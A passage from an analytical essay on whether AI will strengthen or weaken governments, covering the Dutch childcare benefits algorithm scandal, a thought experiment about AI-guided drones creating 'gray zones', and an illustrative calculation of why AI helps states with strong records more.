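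More control could also make people less willing to accept a government's authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that this may happen to an agency if it gives no reasons for its decisions and people cannot challenge them. Dutch tax officials, relying partly on an algorithm that scored people for risk, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Dutch state survived easily, but it had courts, journalists and a parliament that could expose the mistake and replace the ministers. A government without them might not learn how angry people were.

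### Strong states and weak ones

AI may strengthen some governments while others lose territory. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, a self-described thought experiment published in The New Atlantis in spring 2026, imagines such a future. In this scenario, armed groups use cheap AI-guided drones to destroy power stations and water plants far from their bases. Weak states can no longer protect people, and parts of their territory become "gray zones" where warlords or companies backed by great powers take over. Strong states in Europe, North America and East Asia, along with Russia, respond by hardening their borders and monitoring civilians until they resemble police states.

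The essay's main evidence comes from two operations in June 2025. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and hit bombers as far away as Siberia, and Israel launched drones from inside Iran against air defences. Both show that a large territory no longer protects what is deep inside it. But the attackers were states with excellent intelligence services, and Ukraine said its operation took more than a year and a half to prepare. A small armed group could buy similar drones much more easily than it could organise such an attack.

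The essay models the gray zones on the Hudson's Bay Company, which it describes as effectively sovereign over its vast territory. In practice, the company's charter gave it little power over the people who lived there. A company that moved into a gray zone might similarly control a mine, a port and a data centre without governing the people around them.

A better reason to expect strong and weak states to diverge is that AI helps a state more when the registers, bank accounts and officials it depends on are already in place. Suppose AI helps a tax office catch 80% of evasion on recorded income, up from 60%. If evasion is spread evenly between recorded and unrecorded income, a country that records 95% of its people's income would catch an extra 19% of all evasion, while one that records only 20% would catch an extra 4% with the same software.

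Hammond also expects countries to diverge. By the 2040s in his scenario, they have become police states or monarchies, failed states, or open societies with strong digital governments, and stronger states conquer failed neighbours to restore security. But he thinks America might count as a failed state if not for its self-governing cities, while The New Atlantis places North America among the survivors. They disagree about whether the American government will reform in time, and neither offers a way to predict that.

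Weak governments may survive because they too can buy the technology. In November 2021, rebels from Ethiopia's Tigray region were advancing on the capital, and several embassies told their citizens to leave. The government had bought drones abroad, reportedly from Turkey, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. The drones helped the government push the rebels back, and a year later the two sides signed a peace agreement that required the rebels to disarm. The drones did not prevent another rebellion, in the Amhara region, in 2023.
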